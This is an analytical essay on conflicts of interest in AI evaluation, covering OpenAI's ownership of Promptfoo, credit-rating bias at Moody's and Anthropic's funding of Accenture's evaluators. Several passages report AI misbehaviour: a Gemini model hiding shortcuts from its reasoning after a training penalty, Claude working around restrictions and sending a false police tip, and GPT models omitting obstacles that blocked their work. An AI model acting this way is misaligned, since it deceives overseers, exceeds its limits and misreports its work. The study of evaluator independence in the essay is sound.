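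Permission to announce cuts is valuable because an edited report otherwise looks complete. The economists' unravelling argument works only if buyers know there is a result to hide, which they can learn from a notice of redaction. They still can't be sure the result was unfavourable, because a company would also redact a favourable one if it revealed a valuable technique.

The companies were also discussing a rule that would stop reviewers from working at two developers at once. The rule would reduce the risk of leaks but could make it harder to compare developers. METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If the rule covered whole organisations as well as individuals, METR could work with only one of them at a time, which would give that developer more power over METR's work.

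### What developers leave out

Individual disputes can't show how often developers fail to report something. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied evaluations of social impact, which includes bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers. They examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 evaluations published after release, and interviewed developers.

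Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academic researchers, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could give authoritative information about some subjects, such as where their training data came from and how much a model cost to build. In the interviews, developers indicated that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless doing so helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator.

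The survey supports the view that developers publish what is useful to them, but it can't show that they suppress bad results. A developer that reports nothing about bias may have found a serious problem and kept quiet, or it may never have looked. Researchers would need the developer's internal records to know which.

### Bad results that developers publish

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In October 2026, Google described a training accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. It meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

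Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, because it happened in a private training run. A less open company could have published only the 61% fall and called it an improvement. Google had something to gain from disclosing it, since it used the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Still, the result is useful to other developers, and it is embarrassing enough that Google could easily have left it out.

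Anthropic made a more damaging admission the same month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

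In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it. Unlike Google's training accident, this event left a record outside the company, so Anthropic had to consider that someone else might trace the tip to Claude and announce it first. Its report is still evidence of openness, but weaker than if nobody else could have found out.

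OpenAI included unfavourable results in its November 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that added instructions in its coding product, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

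Customers would probably have noticed some of these failures themselves, and it is easier to admit a fault when a partial remedy is ready. The announcement also put the bad results beside better ones. The disclosure still has some value, because a company that wanted only praise could have published the workplace result alone. But admitting these failures hurt OpenAI less than admitting an unsolved fault in its main product would have.

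These cases show that developers publish some of their bad results, but not what share. Suppose two developers each report three serious faults, but one found four and the other found forty. The first has disclosed 75% of the faults it found and the second 7.5%, yet their public records look the same. The second may even look more trustworthy if the three faults it reported are especially embarrassing.

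An auditor with access to the developer's logs could estimate what share of known faults the developer disclosed. Suppose outside researchers find 20 faults in a released model, and the auditor finds that the developer had recorded 12 of them before release but published only three. In this sample, the developer disclosed a quarter of the faults it knew about. The share across all its tests would probably be lower, because developers have more reason to admit faults that outsiders are likely to find anyway.

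## What customers and rivals gain and lose when a developer owns a shared tool

A developer's private testing tools affect outsiders mainly through what it publishes. A shared tool such as Promptfoo also has outside users, some of whom compete with its owner. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo could give those users a better tool, but it also gives OpenAI reasons to favour its own models, neglect its rivals' models and look at what other companies' tests reveal.

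### How integration can improve testing

The main argument for integration is that teams are less likely to skip a test that comes with the platform they already use. OpenAI said that building Promptfoo's tests into Frontier would help companies find and fix problems earlier. The effect could be large, but OpenAI gave no figures for it.

Suppose 100 teams each build an agent with one serious fault. If they have to install a separate testing tool, 60 teams do, and the tool catches 80% of the faults in their agents, or 48. If the platform runs a test by default, 90 teams use it, and a test that catches 70% of the faults in their agents finds 63. The separate tool would find more faults only if the built-in test caught less than about 53%. A slightly biased test that nearly every team runs can therefore prevent more harm than a neutral one that many teams skip, unless the faults it misses are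 the most damaging ones.

A developer also knows things about its model that outsiders don't, because it can test early versions long before release and examine the model's internal workings. Webster and D'Angelo said that joining OpenAI gave them more resources and access to its research on models and how to run them. With that access, they could start writing attacks for a new model while OpenAI was still training it.

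Fixes could come sooner too. If a bank finds that an instruction hidden in a letter fools its assistant, it can filter the letters, but it can't retrain the model. OpenAI can, and every customer then gets the improvement. But OpenAI might train the model on the tool's own attacks, and the model could then pass the test while remaining vulnerable to slightly different tricks. To find out whether the model has improved, testers need attacks that the training team has never seen.

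Integration can also make testing cheaper. Suppose customers would run 100 scans if scans were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A separate toolmaker that spends $10 to run each scan earns the most by charging $55, and customers run 45 scans. Each scan also sends paid requests to a model. If the model's developer earns $20 per scan from those requests and owns the tool, it earns the most by charging $45, and customers run 55 scans. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalisation, because two companies no longer set their profit margins separately. Promptfoo's basic software is already free, so the argument applies only to its paid services.

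### What a contract could supply instead

Most of these benefits don't require ownership. OpenAI could license an outside company's tests and have Frontier run them by default. To get the lower price, it could pay the toolmaker $20 per scan and charge it a flat fee in return. The toolmaker would then also earn the most by charging $45. Promptfoo had already raised millions from investors, so it had other sources of money. METR and other outside evaluators get access to developers' internal information through agreements.

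Ownership is most useful when a developer and a toolmaker can't specify in advance what they will need from each other. Engineers who redesign a model and its tests together every week would struggle to work under a contract that listed each task. OpenAI might also refuse to share its most sensitive research with a separate company that served Anthropic and Google. Once OpenAI owns the toolmaker, it can share that research with less risk, but Anthropic and Google take on more risk by using the tool.

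A developer can get this close cooperation without owning a tool that its rivals use. It can build a private testing team, or hire one, as OpenAI did with the founders of Context.ai. Buying a shared tool also brings the product, its users and perhaps a faster start. These additions benefit the developer commercially, but they do less to make its own models safer.

### Favouring the owner's models

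Many companies use Promptfoo to compare models before they choose one, and OpenAI would like them to choose its own. OpenAI could make the tool support its products first, or select default settings that suit its models. Users can limit this because they can see which models the tool supports and can change the defaults. OpenAI could also lose users if Promptfoo handled only one company's models well, because the tool would then be of little use for comparisons. That risk does less to prevent small advantages, which are harder to notice.

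Promptfoo's visible conduct since March 2026 is consistent with its founders' promise to keep supporting many providers' models. By November, Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* listed more than 90 types of connection, including some to recent models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though many of the others are for hosting services or customers' own programs. After the purchase, new versions added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

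OpenAI's products do have more dedicated connections, with eight entries on the list carrying OpenAI's name, compared with three for Google's products and two for Anthropic's. But at least two of OpenAI's extra entries are older than the deal. Promptfoo added connections to OpenAI's Agents and Codex development kits in October and November 2025, according to its *Release Notes*. OpenAI may also sell more products that need a separate connection.

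How quickly Promptfoo supports new models would be a better test of favouritism than the number of entries. Researchers could use the public release history to count the days between each model's launch and the first version of Promptfoo that supported it. If the wait for Claude and Gemini models grew after March 2026 while the wait for OpenAI's models didn't, that would suggest favouritism. The difference could still have an innocent explanation, because OpenAI's staff know about their own launches in advance.

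Promptfoo's defaults also lean towards OpenAI. Its *Red team Configuration* gives GPT-5 as the default model for writing attacks, which could help or hurt OpenAI's models, depending on how well they resist the kinds of attacks GPT-5 writes. The preference began before the purchase. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo* shows that a version from about August 2025 made GPT-5 the default for new users and added default settings for Google's models.

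The preference for OpenAI's models therefore predates the purchase, but the purchase may make it harder to remove. An independent Promptfoo could have switched to Claude if Claude wrote better attacks, but now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, the switch would advertise a competitor.

### Worse service for rivals

Economists call it foreclosure when a company withholds something its rivals need or supplies them with a worse version. Whether this is profitable depends on how many customers leave the tool and how many switch to the owner's main product.

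Suppose 1,000 companies use a tool to test assistants built on a rival's model. Each company earns the tool's owner $5,000 a year, and would earn the owner another $50,000 by switching to the owner's model. If the owner stops supporting the rival's model and 300 companies abandon the tool, the owner loses $1.5 million, but recovers it if 30 of the remaining companies switch models. The owner loses even less when free users leave, because they pay no fees.

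But even 30 switches may be unrealistic. A bank that has built its assistant on Claude would have to rebuild and retest it to change models, so it would probably change the testing tool first. Langfuse, which competes with Promptfoo, publishes a guide to moving test cases, scoring rules and model comparisons to its own platform. It acknowledges that it has no equivalent of Promptfoo's red-teaming, so customers who need that would find it harder to leave Promptfoo.

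OpenAI has also supported rivals' models in Evals, a tool that it owned from the start. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains how customers could test other companies' models in Evals, in some cases without an account key from the other company. A tool that compares many models attracts customers who wouldn't want one that tested only OpenAI's. Shutting rivals out of a popular tool would do less harm to large developers, which can build replacements, than to a small developer whose customers depend on the tool to decide whether its model is safe to buy.

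Promptfoo's open-source licence is a further limit, because outsiders can copy the code and maintain their own version. Ecosyste.ms lists version 0.121.13, released on 28 May 2026, under the MIT licence, and Promptfoo still had that licence in August. Recorded code changes rose from 8,187 in an April copy of the project's page to 8,699 in the August copy, so development has continued, though one can't tell from the totals which companies' models benefited.

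However, a copy of the code wouldn't include everything. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists many kinds of attack that need Promptfoo's own servers. They include hidden instructions and attempts to reach another user's data, the attacks that the bank in the earlier example most wants to test. Two of the three strategies that Promptfoo's default red-team scan uses to deliver attacks also need its servers.

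Anyone who started a separate version of Promptfoo would have to rebuild much of the red-teaming service, then pay people to keep adding attacks. Promptfoo sells an edition that runs every attack inside the customer's network, but customers still depend on OpenAI for it. The licence protects a bank's ordinary evaluations well but its red-team tests much less.

### Leaks of test data

Test data can show where a competitor's model fails, which businesses use it and what they use it for. OpenAI's researchers could learn from the failures, and its sales staff could approach the businesses. How much OpenAI could see depends on how each customer sets up Promptfoo.

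In a red-team test, the assistant being tested runs where the customer has set it up, but the software that writes the attacks and grades the replies may run elsewhere. If the customer has neither an OpenAI key nor a suitable OpenAI login, Promptfoo's servers do this work by default. They receive the attacks, the assistant's replies, the grading criteria and a description of the application. If the customer has an OpenAI key, the same work goes through the customer's OpenAI account.

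A bank that tests a Claude assistant with these defaults therefore sends its attacks and Claude's replies to OpenAI or a company that OpenAI owns. The bank can avoid most of this by choosing another company's model to write and grade the tests. Promptfoo's servers then usually receive only usage data, such as which commands the bank ran and possibly an email address. But attacks that need Promptfoo's servers still send more than usage data, and Promptfoo warns that its setting for turning off remote generation is "not a network isolation guarantee".

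The published privacy rules don't settle what OpenAI may do with a business's data. Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice*, updated four days after OpenAI announced the purchase, lets Promptfoo share consumers' personal information with "others in our corporate group". The notice doesn't cover information that Promptfoo processes for business customers, so a business customer, such as a bank, would have to check its own contract for a ban on sharing.

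A contract can forbid OpenAI's model and sales teams from using the data, and a scandal could drive away customers of both businesses. But customers would struggle to detect a leak within a single corporate group. If OpenAI's next model became better at something that Claude did badly, Anthropic couldn't tell whether OpenAI had learned from customers' tests or made the improvement independently.

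### Meta's stake in Scale AI

The closest test of how customers react to these risks was Meta's June 2025 investment in Scale AI, a data-labelling company that also published leaderboards comparing models. Nguyen (2025) reported in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* that Meta was paying $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead a new AI unit at Meta but remained on Scale's board.

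Some of Scale AI's customers reacted within days of its deal with Meta. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cited five people familiar with Google's plans to leave. Google had intended to pay Scale about $200 million that year. According to Fortune's *OpenAI continue working Scale AI despite Meta's deal, CFO says* (2025), Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to reduce their work with Scale too. Brendan Foody, who runs Scale's competitor Mercor, described a "huge influx of demand" from departing customers, though he had an interest in encouraging them to leave.

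OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Its finance chief first indicated that it would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI said it was ending the relationship. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* reported that OpenAI said it had been reducing the work over the previous year. If so, Meta's investment didn't start the withdrawal, although it may have made OpenAI less willing to reconsider.

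Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported a worry that Meta might learn about its rivals' AI development. *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, by the investment research firm Sacra, explains that AI developers give suppliers like Scale AI unreleased prompts, product plans and evaluation sets. A rival that saw a private evaluation set could learn what the developer was working on and train its own models on the questions.

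Data Phoenix's *OpenAI and Google are reportedly dropping Scale's services* reports that Scale replied that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. Meta's shares gave it no voting rights it could use to force Scale to hand anything over, which lent this reply some support. But Wang now worked for Meta and sat on Scale's board, and information can pass between companies without a shareholder vote. The early reports described a fear of leaks, so customers seem to have acted on the risk without waiting for proof.

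Their reaction supports the argument that an owner risks losing customers, but that risk may not deter a buyer. Google had planned to spend about 1.4% of what Meta paid on Scale's services that year. Meta also gained Wang and some of his staff, who could work for Meta even if every rival stopped buying from Scale. Similarly, OpenAI could still build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier if many outside users left.

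Google could take $200 million of business away from Scale, but a small company that stopped using Promptfoo would hardly affect OpenAI. However, Promptfoo's users can keep most ordinary evaluations on their own machines, while Scale's customers had to give it confidential material.

The Scale case provides much less evidence about biased scores, because the reported complaints concerned confidential data. In February 2026, about eight months after Meta acquired its stake in Scale, OpenAI recommended Scale's coding test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI could run the test's public tasks itself without telling Scale anything, so Meta's stake created little risk of a leak. A developer may avoid giving confidential work to a supplier that a rival partly owns and still trust one of that supplier's public tests.

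In *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, Sacra predicts that some of Promptfoo's customers will react as Scale's did. Sacra thinks companies that use several providers' models may come to see the tool as biased towards OpenAI and prefer a neutral supplier, even though it still works with those models. This is an analyst's forecast, not a survey of buyers. Renewals of Promptfoo's paid contracts would be better evidence, especially if companies that use several providers' models left at a higher rate than those that use only OpenAI's.

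## Payment and ownership as separate conflicts: the evidence from credit ratings

The reaction to Meta's stake in Scale AI showed that customers fear a rival's ownership, but it did not show whether ownership changes scores. Credit ratings provide better evidence of that. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and two or three agencies often grade the same bond, so researchers can tell when one is more generous than the others. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), changed who paid them in the 1970s, and Moody's got new owners in 2000, so researchers have been able to study payment and ownership separately.

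### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

Moody's started in 1900 as a publisher of statistical manuals on stocks and bonds. For decades, investors paid for its ratings by buying its publications. In the early 1970s, Moody's and other rating agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Economists usually give two reasons for the change. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share manuals instead of each buying one. The railway company Penn Central had also defaulted in 1970, which made other borrowers more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure investors.

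Under this issuer-pays arrangement, a borrower chooses and pays its own rater. It can ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and hire the one that offers the highest, a practice called ratings shopping. The published rating will tend to be too favorable even if every agency is honest, as with the two unbiased testers in the earlier example.

Ratings shopping also gives agencies a reason to relax their standards. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) recounts a Wall Street Journal story about a Moody's managing director who quadrupled the agency's share of the market for rating securities backed by home loans. He did it by replacing nearly all the group's analysts with people willing to use a new and possibly laxer method. Most complex securities of this kind had a rating from only one agency, so investors couldn't see whether another would have been stricter.

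### Ratings when the issuer pays

Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings before S&P, which continued to charge investors until July 1974. For a few years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but different customers paid them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this period as a natural experiment in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After issuers started paying S&P, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

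The rise was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised its other ratings too, so payment is the more likely cause. But the comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid it, since they had more reason to complain about buying a bond that defaulted than about missing a good one.

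*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares one agency's final ratings with its own model's results. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. Investors in the safest slice get paid first, and that slice usually carries the top rating, AAA. The agency's model calculated how large the AAA slice could be, but the agency often allowed a larger one in the 916 CDOs studied.

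If the agency's model allows $325 million of a $500 million pool to carry the AAA rating and the agency adds another $60 million, the bank can sell that $60 million to cautious investors at a higher price, although the loans have not changed. Griffin and Tang found that the agency added most where its model allowed the smallest AAA slices, and that CDOs with larger additions were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next category down.

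An AI evaluator could do something similar by running a sound test and then softening its conclusions. But issuers paid for all these CDO ratings, so Griffin and Tang had no investor-paid ratings for comparison. Their study is better evidence that the agency was lenient than that payment caused the leniency.

More competition doesn't necessarily improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default.

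This fits Strausz's prediction that a certifier with more competitors has less future income to protect. It may not be the whole explanation, because Fitch could have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already becoming more generous for other reasons.

### Moody's and its largest shareholders

The fees gave Moody's a reason to please every issuer. After October 2000, when Moody's became a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, it also had a reason to please the particular issuers its large shareholders had invested in. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, owned an average of 16.4% of Moody's. Davis Selected Advisors, an investment manager, owned 6.9%. Both held shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated, and those companies could borrow more cheaply if Moody's rated their bonds generously.

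Kedia and colleagues examined 9,550 new bonds that both Moody's and S&P rated in those years, and classed 927 as related to Moody's. A bond counted as related if its issuer had made up at least 0.25% of the portfolio of a large Moody's shareholder in each of the past four quarters, and that shareholder had owned at least 5% of Moody's for three years. Only Berkshire and Davis held their stakes long enough to qualify.

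The researchers measured the gap between the two agencies' grades for each bond and checked whether it differed for related bonds. A recession or a weak balance sheet should affect both agencies' grades, so its effect should mostly cancel out in the gap. After adjusting for other features of the bonds and their issuers, they found that Moody's was 0.467 of a notch more generous to related bonds, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+ in S&P's notation. This is equivalent to a one-notch favour for about 47 in every 100 related bonds.

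S&P wasn't unusually harsh on these bonds, and using Fitch as the benchmark also showed Moody's to be more generous. The favour was larger where the shareholders had more at stake:

| Related bonds | Moody's extra generosity, in notches |
|---|---|
| All | 0.467 |
| Issuers in Davis's portfolio | 0.45 |
| Issuers in Berkshire's portfolio | 0.588 |
| The tenth of issuers in which the shareholders owned the largest share | 0.73 |
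| The tenth of issuers that the shareholders had held longest | 0.74 |

Moody's was also slower to downgrade bonds from related issuers. Among 398 cases in which both agencies made the same downgrade within a year of each other, Moody's was about 71 days slower relative to S&P when the issuer was related. There was no significant difference for upgrades, but this is weak evidence because only five of the 168 upgrades involved related issuers.

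Buffett is known as a good judge of companies, so Moody's might have recognised the same strengths in the companies he bought. To test this, the researchers looked at ratings from before the listing. Moody's hadn't favoured companies in the Berkshire and Davis portfolios then, but it did favour the same companies once the two investors were established as its shareholders. Moody's also didn't seem to have better information about these companies. Its more generous ratings didn't go with a lower estimated risk of default, and markets for insurance against default reacted no more strongly when it changed one of these companies' ratings. None of the companies' bonds defaulted within two years of issue, so the researchers couldn't check the ratings against actual defaults.

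Payment is harder to rule out. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that after its listing Moody's became more favourable to issuers than S&P did, especially to clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. The ownership study removes the general change by comparing bonds from the same quarter, but its 2015 version adjusts only for each issuer's size and not for the fees it paid Moody's. If Berkshire and Davis tended to own the clients that paid Moody's most, some of the apparent effect of ownership could be due to fees. However, the favour closely follows the size of the shareholders' stakes, which would be odd if fees were the whole explanation, so ownership probably explains at least part of it.

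The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), reports the same main result, but its abstract describes the evidence that S&P favoured companies in Goldman Sachs's portfolio as weak. The 2015 version called that evidence "significant". Goldman was the only stable large shareholder of S&P's owner, the publisher McGraw-Hill, and only for three quarters. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimated what the ratings of Berkshire-affiliated companies would have been without the listing and found that their actual ratings were persistently higher. This supports the main result, but both studies rely on the same agency and the same event.

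Moody's told the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" and that it had long kept its analysts separate from its commercial business. In April 2009, Moody's cut Berkshire's own rating by two notches, from Aaa to Aa2 (McIntyre, 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). This shows that Moody's was willing to displease its largest shareholder in public. The downgrade is still consistent with an average favour of half a notch, because an agency can delay or soften some downgrades and still make others.

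Nobody has shown that Berkshire or Davis asked for favours. According to Emory Business, Rajgopal said the study didn't prove that analysts had deliberately changed any ratings, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke". Large shareholders have to disclose their American shareholdings publicly, so analysts could have known which companies mattered to Berkshire and Davis without being told.

The sums also make it unlikely that Berkshire directly asked Moody's for better ratings. Kedia and colleagues estimated that a favorable bias of this size saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest. If Berkshire owned 10% of the issuer, its share of the saving would be $40,000 a year, a negligible amount for a company of its size. The bias is easier to explain if Moody's staff tried to please an important shareholder on their own initiative. Promptfoo's staff could likewise make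 the tool more favorable to OpenAI without being asked.

### Differences between raters and toolmakers

A rating agency sells an opinion, and most investors can't repeat the analysis behind it. Promptfoo sells a tool that customers can run and check themselves, so its owner has less room for bias than a rating agency. The two cases are more alike when a regulator sees only the customer's Promptfoo report.

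Financial rules also gave ratings a value that didn't depend on their accuracy. From 1991, for example, American money market funds could hold no more than 5% of their assets in short-term company debt with second-tier ratings. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy has argued that the big agencies prospered because their ratings helped issuers and investors satisfy such rules, whether or not the ratings were informative.

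No major rule yet gives that kind of value to a pass from Promptfoo, but governments are starting to require outside assessment of AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that needs an audit to obey the law will buy one even if readers no longer believe audits, so auditors have less to lose from a reputation for leniency.

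OpenAI has far more control over Promptfoo than Berkshire had over Moody's. Berkshire owned about a sixth of Moody's shares, while OpenAI can choose Promptfoo's managers, set their pay and decide what they build. OpenAI's financial interest is also more direct, because it keeps the revenue from selling its own models. Both differences suggest that the bias could be larger than at Moody's, but a bias of half a notch on a bond scale can't be converted into points on an AI test.

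American regulators once considered a purchase much more like OpenAI's. In 1984, Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest rating agency. The Federal Reserve discouraged the deal. It ruled that if the deal went ahead, Duff and Phelps would have to stop issuing public ratings, on which outsiders would rely, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers. An equivalent rule for AI might let OpenAI own Promptfoo and use it privately, but not let it publish Promptfoo scores as independent evidence about its models.

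Anyone can learn that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, whereas the terms on which a developer pays an evaluator are often private. Evidence from the bond market suggests that this visibility may not reduce the harm from an owner's bias. Berkshire's stake in Moody's was public, yet Kedia and colleagues found no sign that investors discounted the higher ratings. A more generous rating from Moody's went with a similar fall in borrowing costs whether or not the bond was related. This test used only 1,618 bonds and could have missed a modest discount, but professional investors with money at risk should be better than most readers at allowing for a known conflict.

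Payment and ownership also distort results in different ways. An evaluator that wants fees from every developer has a reason to be lenient to all of them, while an owner wants only its own model to do well. Suppose three models each deserve a safety score of 80, and a regulator requires 85. If a fee-seeking evaluator adds six points to every score, all three models wrongly pass, but customers can still see that they are equally safe. If one developer owns the tool and adds six points to its own score, only its model wrongly passes, but customers will prefer it to two others that are just as safe. Leniency caused by fees therefore does more harm when a regulator applies a safety threshold, and an owner's bias does more harm when customers compare suppliers.

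An owner's bias is easier to find in principle, because outsiders can check whether the tool treats the owner's models differently from everyone else's. Kedia and colleagues could detect a half-notch bias at Moody's because two agencies had rated thousands of bonds on matching scales. AI evaluation has no comparable data yet, since developers release only a few major models a year and different evaluators seldom score the same model on the same scale. A bias that large could go unnoticed for years.

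### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

AI evaluations combine payment and ownership in several ways:

| Evaluation | Who pays for the work | Who owns the evaluator or tool |
|---|---|---|
| A bank tests its assistant with Promptfoo | The bank | OpenAI owns the tool |
| Accenture evaluates Claude | Anthropic | Accenture's shareholders |
| METR studies Anthropic's research | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | No one, as METR is a nonprofit |
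| A developer's safety team tests the developer's model | The developer | The developer |

The second of these is a straightforward case of the issuer-pays model. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

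Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and will fund the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. This is unusually frank for a client. Paying Accenture is still reasonable if the alternative is fewer outsiders inside the company, but Anthropic's frankness doesn't make Accenture less dependent on its client's approval.

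How much the money matters depends on whether one considers Accenture as a whole or Faculty alone. The $1 billion is an expected investment, not a fee. Even if Anthropic paid all of it to Accenture in equal annual payments of $200 million, each would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that. Faculty is much smaller, and its managers might find it much harder to lose their largest evaluation client. The Moody's director who replaced his analysts was likewise trying to win business for one group, not to save the whole company.

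Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be the larger conflict. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership in which the two companies would form a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude. They also planned to give tens of thousands of Accenture's developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and to launch a joint offering for corporate technology chiefs. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is now the largest user of Claude Code.

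Accenture therefore earns money when its clients adopt Claude. If its evaluators found a serious fault, they could hurt sales in another part of their own company, even if Anthropic accepted the finding without complaint. Paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund could leave this conflict in place, because the conflict comes from Accenture's consulting work, not the evaluation fee.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This gives it less reason to favour Claude over ChatGPT, but it still has a reason to avoid findings that would make companies wary of AI in general. It also has some reason not to be too lenient, since a consultancy that recommended an unsafe model to hundreds of clients would have to answer to all of them.

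A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably passes the financial test. It is less clear that it passes the operational test, because it has built a dedicated practice around Claude and given Claude Code to so many of its programmers, although its deal with OpenAI suggests it could switch.

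The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has objected to this way of choosing evaluators. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes and academics also test models, but the criticism is fair for most of the evidence that developers publish at launch.

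Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio, and OpenAI has four outside assessors. Several evaluators competing for the same few clients could lead to the ratings shopping that harmed the bond market, but only if the client can discard results it doesn't like. A developer that can block or delay reports can hire four evaluators and let the public see only the most favorable report. If every evaluator can publish, hiring more of them just adds more opinions. The right to publish is therefore more important than the number of evaluators.

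### Donors, colleagues and conflict policies

Evaluators that take no fees from developers still need money, and much of it comes from people with ties to AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps these ties for the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also give to the charities that fund the evaluators, and staff who move freely among all three. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about an environmental inspector with the same ties to BP and Shell.

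A donor with AI shares is somewhat like Berkshire, funding a rater while owning part of a company that the rater evaluates. But Berkshire had no obvious reason to want harsh ratings for companies it owned, whereas many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. They may welcome an evaluation that embarrasses a company in which they hold shares, so it is hard to predict whether their influence would raise or lower its score.

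Donors' influence on the choice of questions is easier to predict. Donors who worry most about catastrophe will tend to fund evaluators who study it. Every resulting report could be honest, yet a developer's record on discrimination or privacy might get much less attention. Kalkar and colleagues similarly object that current plans for outside verification concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect how ordinary organisations use AI.

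Social ties are a separate problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. Those rules are strict partly because there are many accountants to choose from. But few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and a large share of them have worked at an AI company or know people who do.

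Neither critic shows that these ties changed a finding. Bak-Coleman documents connections but doesn't compare the findings of connected and unconnected evaluators, the way Kedia and colleagues compared Moody's with S&P. METR's published record is some evidence against a strong bias towards Anthropic, since METR has criticised the company's staff survey and published an estimate of the company's research speed that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. But readers can't know what METR would have written if its staff had no friends at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also argues that outsiders need to be able to trust an evaluator, so the appearance of a conflict matters even if nobody acts on it.

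METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets much the same test. Staff must write down every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. By contrast, American regulators found in 2011 that two of the larger rating agencies had no specific policy for issuers that were also significant shareholders.

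A written policy is weak evidence by itself, because Moody's also said it had measures to keep commercial interests away from its analysts. METR's test is also weak because METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think. They could ask outsiders instead, or publish the full list of conflicts with each assessment and let readers judge.

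## What happened when manufacturers tested their own products

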